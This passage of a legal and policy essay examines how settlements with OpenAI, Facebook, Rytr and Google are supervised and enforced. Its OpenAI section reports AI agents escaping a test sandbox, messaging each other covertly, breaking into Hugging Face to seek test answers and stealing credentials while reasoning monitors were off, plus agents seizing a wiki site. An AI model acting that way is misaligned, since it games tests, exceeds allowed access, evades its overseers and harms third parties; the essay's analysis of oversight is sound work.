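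The memorandum names no standing monitor and sets no stipulated penalty. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides have accepted its jurisdiction (paragraph 24). That avoids the problem in *Kokkonen*, where no federal court had power to enforce the parties' settlement, but the attorney general would still have to file a new case and prove the breach before a judge could order anything. It is hard to put a dollar figure on what the people of California lose when a director weighs profit in a safety decision, so the likely remedy is an order to perform rather than damages. For a first breach, OpenAI might therefore face little more than that order, legal fees and bad publicity.

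OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own because both sides must consent in writing (paragraph 27), but a future attorney general could agree to release the company. The state's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having supplied complete information, and the attorney general reserved all other rights (paragraphs 22 and 28). If Bonta learned that OpenAI had hidden a material fact, he could argue that the promise no longer bound him. By then the restructuring would be complete, and a court might be reluctant to unwind a company with thousands of shareholders and employees.

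### The first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its power came from a lawsuit unrelated to enforcing the memorandum. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), he said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that there had been no pushback. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a press release, but his leaves out which models were delayed, for how long and why. Without the lawsuit, the public might not have known of the delays.

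The same report, published in September 2026, rated OpenAI's compliance with each commitment.

| Not For Private Gain's rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N control, committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general, committee's approval right |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule, resources for the nonprofit, independent majority |
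| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director, annual report |

The largest group is "presumed compliant," which mostly means that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had complied. For example, the frequency and content of the meetings are not public, and neither is the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Three of the report's five authors work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which has sued OpenAI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. They are not neutral, but they gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence of compliance, and most of their criticism is about missing information.

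For example, they doubted that the nonprofit had enough resources to oversee the PBC. They found no public sign that it had any staff dedicated to this work, although it had hired people to make grants, and it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. A committee of part-time directors with no staff will have trouble questioning a large company's engineers. It is less clear whether this breaches the memorandum. The PBC has to supply what the nonprofit reasonably requires, so it may not have broken its promise if the nonprofit's board never asked for safety staff.

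On September 9, 2026, OpenAI appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board only. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year under the agreements, calls this the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move because it followed an uproar over safety. The appointment did come several weeks before the deadline, however. California's text calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on that board, which could be read to mean someone who was already a director in 2025. Delaware's version omits the word "current", and the review accepts that Christiano meets the requirement.

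After Christiano joined the nonprofit's board, nine of its eleven directors also sat on the PBC's board. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, were appointed to both boards in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. The overlap matters for the Class N shares because, if the PBC's directors put profit ahead of safety, the structure's remedy is for the nonprofit's board to remove them, and most of the people voting would be voting on themselves. Kolter and Christiano have only two of the eleven votes. They can ask difficult questions, and Kolter's committee can hold up a model, but they cannot replace the company's leadership without help from directors whose conduct might be at issue.

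When the deal was announced, a critic interviewed by CalMatters said that the safety committee needed more independence to work effectively. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, had wanted the state to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to a separate nonprofit, as in the earlier case of Blue Cross of California. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reports that in May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and says that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. The evidence about the shareholdings came from *Musk v. Altman*. OpenAI does not have to give 21 days' notice of such a contract.

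The annual report seems not to have appeared by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the agreement. Not For Private Gain had expected it in the autumn and listed what it should cover, including how the committee had used its authority and what the company had told the committee about safety incidents. OpenAI might argue that "at least annually" means once per calendar year, which would give it until December 31. Either way, a missing report has no automatic consequence, and Bonta or Jennings would have to decide that it was worth a complaint.

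### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026 the agreements faced a much harder challenge. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. AI agents running on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI, KQED reports, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible.

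Not For Private Gain collects earlier warnings from OpenAI's technical report and other accounts. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on July 7. Its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

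Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI may have broken the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The warnings suggest that OpenAI handled the testing carelessly, but they are weak evidence that it broke this rule. Paragraph 8 binds the PBC's directors, and staff seem to have made the decisions on June 27 and July 7. The paragraph also limits what directors may consider but sets no standard of competence, so a board could consider only the mission and still fail to ask whether the sandbox worked. The case for a breach would be stronger if a director had pressed for the tests to resume in order to meet a launch date, but there is no public evidence of this.

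The case for a failure of oversight is stronger. The committee has authority over model development as well as deployment, so it could probably have ordered the tests to stop if it had known about the trouble. But Kolter is entitled only to the safety information that the PBC's directors receive, so if managers had not told the directors about the message board, he had no right to hear about it either. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of whether the committee learned of the earlier sandbox failures. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, which is a sensible role, but it began after the damage was done.

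None of the supervisory terms required OpenAI to alert California. The escape was not a change of control, so it triggered neither the 21-day notice nor the paid expert. The first annual report was months away. OpenAI might have mentioned the message board at a quarterly meeting, but the next one could have fallen weeks after the attack, and nothing in paragraph 18 specifically required OpenAI to bring it up. A standing monitor with access to incident logs might have asked on June 28 why the tests were continuing.

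Later incidents gave more reason to doubt that OpenAI would voluntarily disclose what it knew. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI responded that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. On September 16 it published a framework for disclosing misaligned behavior and the first six reports under it. That is an improvement, but the company still decides which cases qualify for disclosure.

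### California goes to court

California's memorandum did not put it ahead of states without one. In August a group of states wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, as Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports, and Alabama followed with a subpoena. Bonta told Politico that he had been "engaged with this incident since the start," according to the summary in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena later that month. The meetings may have given him earlier or better information than Alabama had, but he used much the same tool to demand documents.

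On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its statute on stopping public nuisances, but lists no claim for breach of contract. Neither the complaint's introduction nor the detailed account of the claims in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) mentions the memorandum. Bonta is not suing to enforce the 2025 bargain, though his lawyers could still use it as evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

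Under the first claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as strictly controlled and constantly monitored, and that it let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. Under the second, he argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people, and that its danger outweighs its social value. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test and develop its models safely. He also seeks the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

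A lawyer has good reason to choose these laws over the memorandum, because they cover the PBC directly, they carry penalties, and a false statement about monitoring is easier to prove than a director's improper motive. The penalties could still be small. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged as one violation, the two named defendants would owe about $400,000 between them. Counting each of the 17,000 or so actions in the Hugging Face attack would make the total $85 million, less than 0.02% of the $500 billion valuation implied by the Foundation's stake in 2025. A court could also count the people who were misled, which might make the total far larger. For now, the orders and the surrender of profits look like the more serious threats.

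Naming the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant is awkward because the Foundation was supposed to supervise the PBC under the memorandum, yet the complaint treats the two together as "OpenAI." Any penalty the Foundation paid would also come out of charitable assets that the same attorney general has a duty to protect.

Bonta's complaint about withheld information is the best evidence of how well the monitoring worked. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, a year of scheduled meetings, a promise of timely information and subpoenas all failed to get the state a list of OpenAI's security failures, and it had to sue for one. The memorandum would have been more useful here if it had named the records OpenAI must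 hand over and set a daily penalty for delay.

OpenAI disputes this. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times, has not stonewalled, and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to stronger safeguards. OpenAI did tell the state about the losses of control, so it cannot have withheld everything. IBTimes UK notes that these incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, though Bonta's phrase "80 known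 incidents" could leave that impression. Both sides may be describing the same exchanges accurately, because a company can give many briefings and still withhold the underlying records. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could help by leading a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents better, and by producing a fuller account of what happened through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Such an order would give California the continuing supervision it did not get in 2025, enforceable through contempt of court. The fuller account may depend on the case not settling early, and OpenAI has good reasons to settle before its internal records come out. Fiss's worry about settlements applies here, since a judge who had never heard the evidence would be less able to supervise the settlement.

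Bonta may also get another chance to bargain. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. If that requires a change to the Class N rights, the nonprofit will have to give 21 days' notice, and investors would probably not welcome an unresolved dispute with the state. Bonta could then ask for what is missing from the memorandum.

One model for a standing monitor already exists. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, and would have a secure place to work on site. That arrangement is closer to a standing monitor than anything in the 2025 agreements, but OpenAI set it up voluntarily, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to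 keep the assessors or show California their findings.

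## Federal Trade Commission orders against Facebook and Rytr

Unlike OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware, a consent order with the FTC can require a company to keep hiring an assessor, usually for 20 years, and the company can face heavy fines for violating the order. But the supervision still depends on the people who carry it out. Facebook broke a 2012 order while its assessor was approving its privacy controls. In 2025 the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, 371 days after issuing it.

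### How the FTC makes and reopens an order

An FTC case starts with an investigation, in which the agency can demand documents and testimony. If the commissioners believe the company has acted unfairly or deceptively, they can issue a complaint, and the company can avoid litigation by accepting an order at the same time. No judge then hears evidence, so the complaint remains a set of allegations. If the company later breaks the order, the FTC can refer the breach to the Justice Department, which can sue it in federal court.

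Section 5(b) of the FTC Act also allows the commissioners to tighten, otherwise alter, or set aside a final order if changes in the facts or the law, or the public interest, require it. They first send the company an "order to show cause," which lists the proposed changes and the reasons for them. The company has thirty days to answer. If it does not object, or if its objections raise no factual dispute, the commissioners can decide without a hearing. If there is a substantial dispute about the facts, they must hold one.

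### Facebook's order and its assessor

In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly letting others see it, for example by sharing data with outside app developers and advertisers and by keeping photos accessible after people deleted their accounts. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), Facebook denied wrongdoing but accepted an order that became final in 2012. The order barred it from misrepresenting how private its users' information was. It also required a comprehensive privacy program "reasonably designed" to deal with the privacy risks of new and existing products. An outside assessor had to report on the program every two years, and Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do it.

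In 2014 a researcher used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and about their friends, and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. The data covered tens of millions of people, most of whom had not taken the quiz. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, and the public learned its scale in March 2018. Between those dates, PwC issued a report on the two years to February 2017, which concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

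An assessor tests *controls*, the routines meant to carry out a company's policies. If Facebook's program requires staff to investigate complaints about apps, for instance, the assessor checks that a procedure exists and looks for evidence that staff investigated a sample of complaints. The assessor does not normally ask whether the policy is good for users. At the time of the quiz, Facebook's rules allowed an app to collect data about its users' friends, so the collection was not a control failure. The researcher broke the rules by passing the data on, but that happened outside Facebook's systems, where a test of Facebook's routines was unlikely to find it.

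Assessors can also miss breaches because they check only a sample. Suppose a company handles 10,000 complaints about apps in a year and mishandles 1% of them. An assessor who checks 40 complaints chosen at random has a 67% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). One of the 100 mishandled complaints could concern an app that took data from millions of people. "Reasonable assurance" allows for some misses of this kind.

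A report on controls also does not establish whether the company's statements to users are true. When the government sued Facebook in 2019 for breaking its order, two of its three main allegations were that Facebook had misled people about how far they could control their data and what outsiders could see. An assessor could have approved every control without reading the settings page as an ordinary user would. Some antitrust monitors can inspect a company's source code, and such an inspection would at least have shown what data apps could collect.

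The government's third allegation, that the privacy program was not reasonably designed, concerned the main question PwC was supposed to judge. The FTC said that Facebook enforced its rules less severely against developers who brought it a lot of revenue. An assessor who compared penalties across developers might have noticed this. But Facebook was paying PwC, and an assessor that challenges its client risks losing it. There is no public proof that this conflict of interest affected PwC's work, and a less conflicted firm using the same methods might well have reached the same conclusion.

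### The $5 billion settlement

The government alleged in its complaint that Facebook began violating the 2012 order within months, according to Light Reading's *FTC says Facebook/Meta violated $5B 2020 privacy order* (2023). But the FTC did not open its investigation until 2018, after the press had exposed Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which took effect in April 2020. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, arguing that it did not fix the problems that had led to the violations and would not deter new ones.

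The new order requires the assessor to gather and test evidence independently, no longer relying mainly on what managers say, and lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor. Facebook also had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify compliance and could face penalties himself for a false certification.

The FTC proposed a third set of terms in 2023. The table compares some of the main provisions.

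| Subject | 2012 order | 2020 order | Proposed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products | Privacy program must address their risks | Documented privacy review before each launch | No launch until the assessor confirms in writing that the program has no material gaps |
| Reporting problems | No duty to report each incident | Report any compromise of data on 500 or more users | Also report violations of the company's own privacy commitments |
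| Data on under-18s | No specific limit | No specific limit | No profiting from it |

The proposed rule on launches is close to a self-executing term. Under the 2020 order, an assessor who finds a serious gap reports it, and officials then decide whether to act. Under the proposal, the company could not launch anything new without the assessor's written approval, even if the FTC did nothing. A bad report would harm the company much more, so the company would have a much stronger reason to press the assessor for a good one. The FTC's power to remove the assessor would therefore matter more.

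### Whether the system works

Defenders of consent orders can point to Facebook's $5 billion penalty. The 2012 order did not prevent the violations, but without it the FTC would have had far less power to fine the company for misleading its users. The FTC could not afford to station its own staff at every company under an order, and an assessor costs the public nothing.

The redesigned role also led to a critical report, even though the company paid the assessor. The assessor who reviewed the period from October 25, 2020 to April 22, 2021 found gaps and weaknesses in the program, and the FTC relied on these findings when it reopened the order. The public version redacts the number of gaps and the areas they affected, so outsiders cannot judge how serious they were. Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021, says that the FTC's preliminary findings were inaccurate or incomplete.

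The FTC did not propose changes to the 2020 order until May 2023, two years after the period the assessor had reviewed, and those changes are still not in force. In the deterrence model, the order probably raised *d*, the chance of detection, but *e*, the chance that somebody acts on the assessor's findings, has stayed low.

Meta can also afford the $5 billion fine, which is about one month of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge imposed a much larger penalty, ordering Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading users about data privacy (Los Angeles Times, *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy*, 2026). The state had sued over the Cambridge Analytica affair, and a jury counted 43 million violations, or about $580 each. One finding was that Facebook had promised to notify users when an app misused their data and had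 deliberately not done so. Meta plans to appeal, and a court may reduce or overturn an award this large. But New Mexico won it by proving to a jury that public promises were false, without a consent order, an assessor or years of reports.

States have tried to improve on the FTC's model. In August 2026 Meta settled with 29 states over alleged harm to children. Under the consent decree, which a federal judge approved, Meta and a committee of the states jointly choose an independent auditor, who must publish summaries of the audit reports (Hunton, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms*, 2026). Because Meta does not choose alone, the auditor has less reason to please it. The auditor can also contact the attorneys general directly, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026).

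### Who can change Meta's order

The FTC voted 3–0 to reopen Meta's order in May 2023, though Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya questioned whether the limits on using minors' data were closely enough related to the earlier violations. The law firm Kelley Drye called the proposal extraordinary in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data*, and noted that the 2020 order was already a modification of the 2012 one. The objection has some force, because if the FTC can keep adding terms to an old settlement, it may never have to prove a new case in court, and companies will be warier of settling.

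Meta asked Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2020 settlement, to stop the FTC. That settlement consisted of a short court order for the $5 billion payment and an attachment of detailed privacy terms, which the FTC then issued as its own order. Kelly ruled in November 2023 that the attachment was not part of his order, so he had no power over it. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in *United States v. Facebook, Inc.* (2025). Under *Kokkonen*, his power depended on whether his order included the attached terms. The two documents were ambiguous, but in his 2020 opinion Kelly had described his order as imposing those terms and had warned Facebook of harsher penalties for breaking them. The appeals court concluded that the attachment was part of the order and sent the case back to Kelly to consider Meta's arguments.

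A clause that normally helps the party seeking enforcement was now helping Meta, which argues that only the court can change the terms. If Meta is right, the FTC would probably have to convince a judge that circumstances had changed, perhaps under a test like the one in *Rufo*, rather than rely on its own view of the public interest. In April 2026 the government replied that Meta had settled knowing that the law allows the FTC to modify its own orders, with review by an appeals court afterward, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing about it at a hearing on November 12, 2026. The 2020 order therefore remains in force without the changes the FTC proposed three and a half years ago.

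### Rytr's order and its cancellation

Rytr's customers use its generative AI to write text such as emails, advertisements and, until the FTC intervened, product reviews. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint alleging that Rytr gave people the means to deceive consumers and that the review service was itself unfair. Users could enter a few words and get a detailed review with specific claims unrelated to what they had entered. Some had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and on December 16, 2024, the commissioners approved an order that banned it from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The ban was to last 20 years, according to Inside Privacy, the blog of the law firm Covington. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

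President Trump made Ferguson chairman the following month. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation." On December 22, 2025, the FTC, whose only members were then Ferguson and Mark Meador, set Rytr's order aside.

The FTC did not claim that anything had changed since 2024. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025), it used the public-interest ground in section 5(b) and argued that the original complaint had never described a violation. Its reasoning went as follows:

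- A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it supplies deceptive marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The 2024 complaint described none of these. It acknowledged an honest use, drafting a review that the customer then edits, and it did not allege that anyone had published a false review.
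- A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The complaint offered no evidence of harm and dismissed the benefits without examining them.
- An order that corrects no violation does not protect anyone, so any burden it places on AI development is undue.

In his 2024 dissent, Ferguson had argued that the FTC's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and printers, since someone could use them to write a false advertisement. The comparison is imperfect because a pencil, unlike Rytr's tool, does not make up the details of a hotel stay. But the complaint cited no published fake review, which was a real weakness, especially in a case for a 20-year ban.

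Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived its procedural rights, so the FTC did not have to issue an order to show cause, wait thirty days for an answer or hold a hearing. The rule gives the right to answer only to the company under the order. Consumers who rely on reviews and businesses that compete against fake ones had no formal part in the decision, and they would probably have struggled to challenge it in court. When the FTC tried to tighten Meta's order, Meta had ample money to fight the change, and the litigation has lasted more than three years. An order is therefore much easier to loosen than to tighten, since the company will nearly always agree to loosen it.

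### Correcting a bad order or abandoning a good one

An agency should be able to cancel an order it should never have issued. Otherwise a company that settled because it could not afford to fight would be bound by a mistaken order for 20 years. There is fair evidence that the FTC was correcting a mistake in Rytr's case. Ferguson had made the same legal objections in September 2024, before he was chairman and ten months before the AI Action Plan, so he did not invent them to suit the policy. The FTC has also continued to act against false claims about AI. In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 for misleading customers about an "active listening" marketing service that supposedly used AI.

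The concern is that the FTC could cancel a sound order by the same procedure. If the FTC had strong evidence that a developer lied about its safety tests, it might obtain an order requiring outside checks before each release. A later commission that disliked the order could declare the complaint inadequate, obtain the company's consent and cancel the checks. Nobody in the proceeding would have any reason to defend the original evidence, and no court would have ruled on it. Instead of cancelling Rytr's order outright, the FTC could also have used the same power to replace the ban with a narrower rule, such as one against inventing details that the user had not supplied.

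A court judgment offers better protection against the FTC giving up an order, because a judge has to approve any change even if both sides want it. The appeals court's ruling on Facebook may therefore help keep Meta bound by the 2020 terms. If those terms belong to Kelly's order, a future commission would probably need his agreement to release Meta from them. The same rule would also make it harder for the FTC to strengthen an order.

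The FTC may soon have to decide what to ask of the largest AI developers. On September 30, 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies. Anthropic, which filed to go public that day, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. As of November 4, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no dates for the testimony (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic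 van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*). The demands gather evidence and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. If the investigation ends in a settlement, the companies will probably get consent orders, which Ferguson's successors could reopen.

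## Google's commitments to French news publishers

A *commitment decision* is the European counterpart of an FTC consent order. A competition authority tells a company its concerns, and the company offers commitments to address them. If the authority accepts the commitments, it makes them legally binding and closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, used a commitment decision in 2022 to require Google to negotiate payments with news publishers. French publishers can start much of the procedure themselves and, if talks fail, have arbitrators set the price, whereas Facebook users could only complain and wait under the FTC's orders against the company.

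### From a new right to a binding bargain

In July 2019 the French parliament gave news publishers and agencies a *related right*, which is similar to copyright and lets them authorize online uses of their articles, photos and videos and be paid for them. The law implemented an EU directive adopted that April. According to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, France was the first member state to implement the directive, and the law aimed to end the "pillage" of the press by digital platforms.

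Google responded by offering no payment to any publisher. The law allowed publishers to grant free licenses, and few could risk disappearing from the country's dominant search engine. In November 2019 an alliance of newspapers (APIG), a magazine publishers' union and the news agency Agence France-Presse complained to the authority. On April 9, 2020, the authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith while the investigation continued.

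In July 2021 the authority fined Google €500 million for disobeying its orders. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité accepts Google's commitments*, Google had spent almost the whole three-month negotiating period steering publishers toward a license for a new product, Showcase, although they wanted to discuss payment for existing uses. It had also refused to pay publications that lacked an official certification as general and political news. The authority added a penalty of €300,000 for each day that Google failed to make a proper offer, starting two months after a complainant asked to reopen talks.

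Google then offered commitments. The authority invited comments from publishers and trade bodies, held a hearing, and obtained ten changes before Google's final version of May 9, 2022. According to France's note in the OECD's *Coopération lors de la conception de mesures correctives en matière de concurrence* (2025), the authority had this leverage because it can reject an offer, or accept it only if the company changes it. The authority accepted the final version on June 21, for five years, renewable once. Google also dropped its appeal against the €500 million fine.

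By then Google had reached deals with Agence France-Presse and with groups representing newspapers and magazines, BNN Bloomberg reported. The fine and the daily penalty were probably the main reason these large complainants got deals. The commitments mattered more to publishers that had no deal and could not have fought for one.

### How a publisher gets an offer

A publisher first fills in an online form identifying its websites and signs a confidentiality agreement. Google then has ten working days to send the publisher a data report, or fifteen if an association is negotiating for a group. Within three months of the request, Google must make an offer based on "transparent, objective and non-discriminatory" criteria. It can offer zero but must justify it. Google must also propose an update at least once a year, so that payment changes with use. A class settlement such as Anthropic's with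 authors, by contrast, pays for past copying.

The data report covers how often Google displayed the publisher's content in France, how often users clicked on it, and how much Google earned from related advertising. If the publisher requests more data, Google has fifteen working days to supply it.

Google also promised to keep displaying the publisher's content in the same way during the talks, and not to let the talks or their result affect how it indexes, ranks or presents that content. Payment for the related right must be separate from any other business between Google and the publisher, so Google cannot, for example, make it depend on an advertising contract.

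A *monitoring trustee* is an outside firm, approved by the regulator and usually paid by the company, that checks compliance. US antitrust judgments against Microsoft and Google give similar work to technical committees. The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, approved the advisory firm Accuracy as Google's trustee in October 2022. Accuracy's duties, listed in the authority's *Droits Voisins* (2022), include meeting Google every month, reporting to the authority every quarter and alerting it without delay to any breach. Accuracy also gives opinions on disputes, and these opinions bind Google but not the publishers.

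If the three months pass without a deal, either side can ask an arbitration tribunal to set the payment. Publishers can have Google pay the arbitrators' fees, including on appeal.

| Step | Who can start it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Open talks and get an offer | Publisher | Google, within three months |
| Get extra data | Publisher | Accuracy, if Google objects |
| Challenge a finding that a site is ineligible | Publisher | Accuracy, with binding effect on Google |
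| Set the payment after failed talks | Publisher or Google | Arbitrators |
| Declare a breach and impose a fine | The authority, with or without a complaint | The authority |
| Renew the commitments in 2027 | The authority | The authority |

Arbitration is not self-executing, because somebody still has to decide what the publisher gets, but it does not depend on officials having the time or the will to act. It also changes which offers a publisher should accept. If arbitrators would probably award €50,000 and the publisher would spend €15,000 on lawyers, it should refuse any offer below €35,000, whereas without arbitration it might take anything above zero. To make this calculation, the publisher has to estimate the award, and for that it needs Google's data.

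### Offers that publishers could not check

By August 18, 2023, about a year after the commitments took effect, 38 publishers and other organizations had asked for talks, 23 had received offers, and seven had signed. Another six had reached the end of the three months without a deal, and none had gone to arbitration.

The Autorité de la concurrence's full account of the case, *Décision n° 24-D-03 du 15 mars 2024* (2024), suggests a reason. Google first calculated the total it owed all French publishers. For its search engine, it divided the advertising revenue of each results page equally among the unpaid results and put the press results' shares into a pool. If a page earned €1 and three of its ten unpaid results came from the press, €0.30 went into the pool. Google then applied a percentage to the pool, added amounts for its other services, and divided the total among publishers according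 to their share of traffic from search engines, as estimated by the analytics company SimilarWeb.

A publisher that asked could get its own traffic figure but not the total that Google divided it by. Suppose, using invented numbers, that €10 million is to be shared and a site has 2 million visits. If all publishers together have 1 billion visits, the site's share is €20,000. If Google uses a total of 1.25 billion, the share falls to €16,000. The publisher could calculate the total from its offer but could not check whether it was right. The authority's investigators calculated the total from several offers based on the same method and year, and got different results when all should have been the same.

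Other choices reduced the payments. Google left out results that showed only a headline, which made up between 20% and 30% of press displays on Google News in September 2022. It also gave little weight to *indirect revenue*, the money it earns when news draws people to its services, where they search again and see more advertising. The authority regarded this as the largest part of the value of news to Google.

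The lack of data probably discouraged arbitration, because publishers could not tell whether an offer was low enough to contest. The amounts may also have been too small to justify it. Google paid nothing below a minimum of €100, so some publishers would have earned less than that. Even if the arbitrators are free, a publisher has little reason to bring a case that costs more to prepare than it is likely to win. Joining a collecting society or trade association spreads that cost, which is Galanter's remedy for one-shotters, and several groups did negotiate this way.

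### Google and its trustee

Accuracy, the trustee, concluded in its first quarterly report, dated January 16, 2023, and again in April, that Google's offers were not transparent enough. The authority opened a case on its own initiative on July 20, and its investigators sent Google their findings in October. Google settled in December, and the authority issued its decision on March 15, 2024, almost 20 months after the commitments became binding and 14 months after the trustee's first report. That is a long wait for a small publisher losing money, but the FTC took much longer with Facebook, opening its investigation about six years after the 2012 order.

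Google made the job of the trustee, Accuracy, harder. In November 2022 it launched an automated system for handling requests and offers without telling Accuracy, which learned of it by chance in a phone call three weeks later. Google took 43 days on average to pay invoices that were due on receipt. When experts hired by Accuracy wrote a report on which publications were eligible for payment, Google refused to let the report go to publishers it had ruled ineligible, although they needed it most.

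The commitments required Accuracy to talk to Google whenever it doubted Google's compliance, and to inform the authority of any breach without delay. Google argued that it should therefore hear of doubts before the authority did. The authority saw this as Google's attempt to gain time to change its behavior before investigators learned of a possible violation. Google later accepted that Accuracy's duty to talk to Google did not give the company a grace period.

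For months, Google also gave Accuracy only references to its internal rules as evidence that it was keeping its promises on display, ranking and separate business dealings. The authority held that a company fails to comply with a commitment if it does not supply the evidence a trustee needs to verify it. A company therefore gains little from lowering *d*, the chance of detection, by withholding evidence, because the regulator does not have to prove what that evidence would have shown.

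The authority also overruled its trustee, Accuracy, which thought that Google had met the three-month deadline because every offer had arrived on time. The authority reasoned that Google had promised an offer that met the agreed standards, so an opaque offer did not meet the deadline even if it arrived on time.

### The fine

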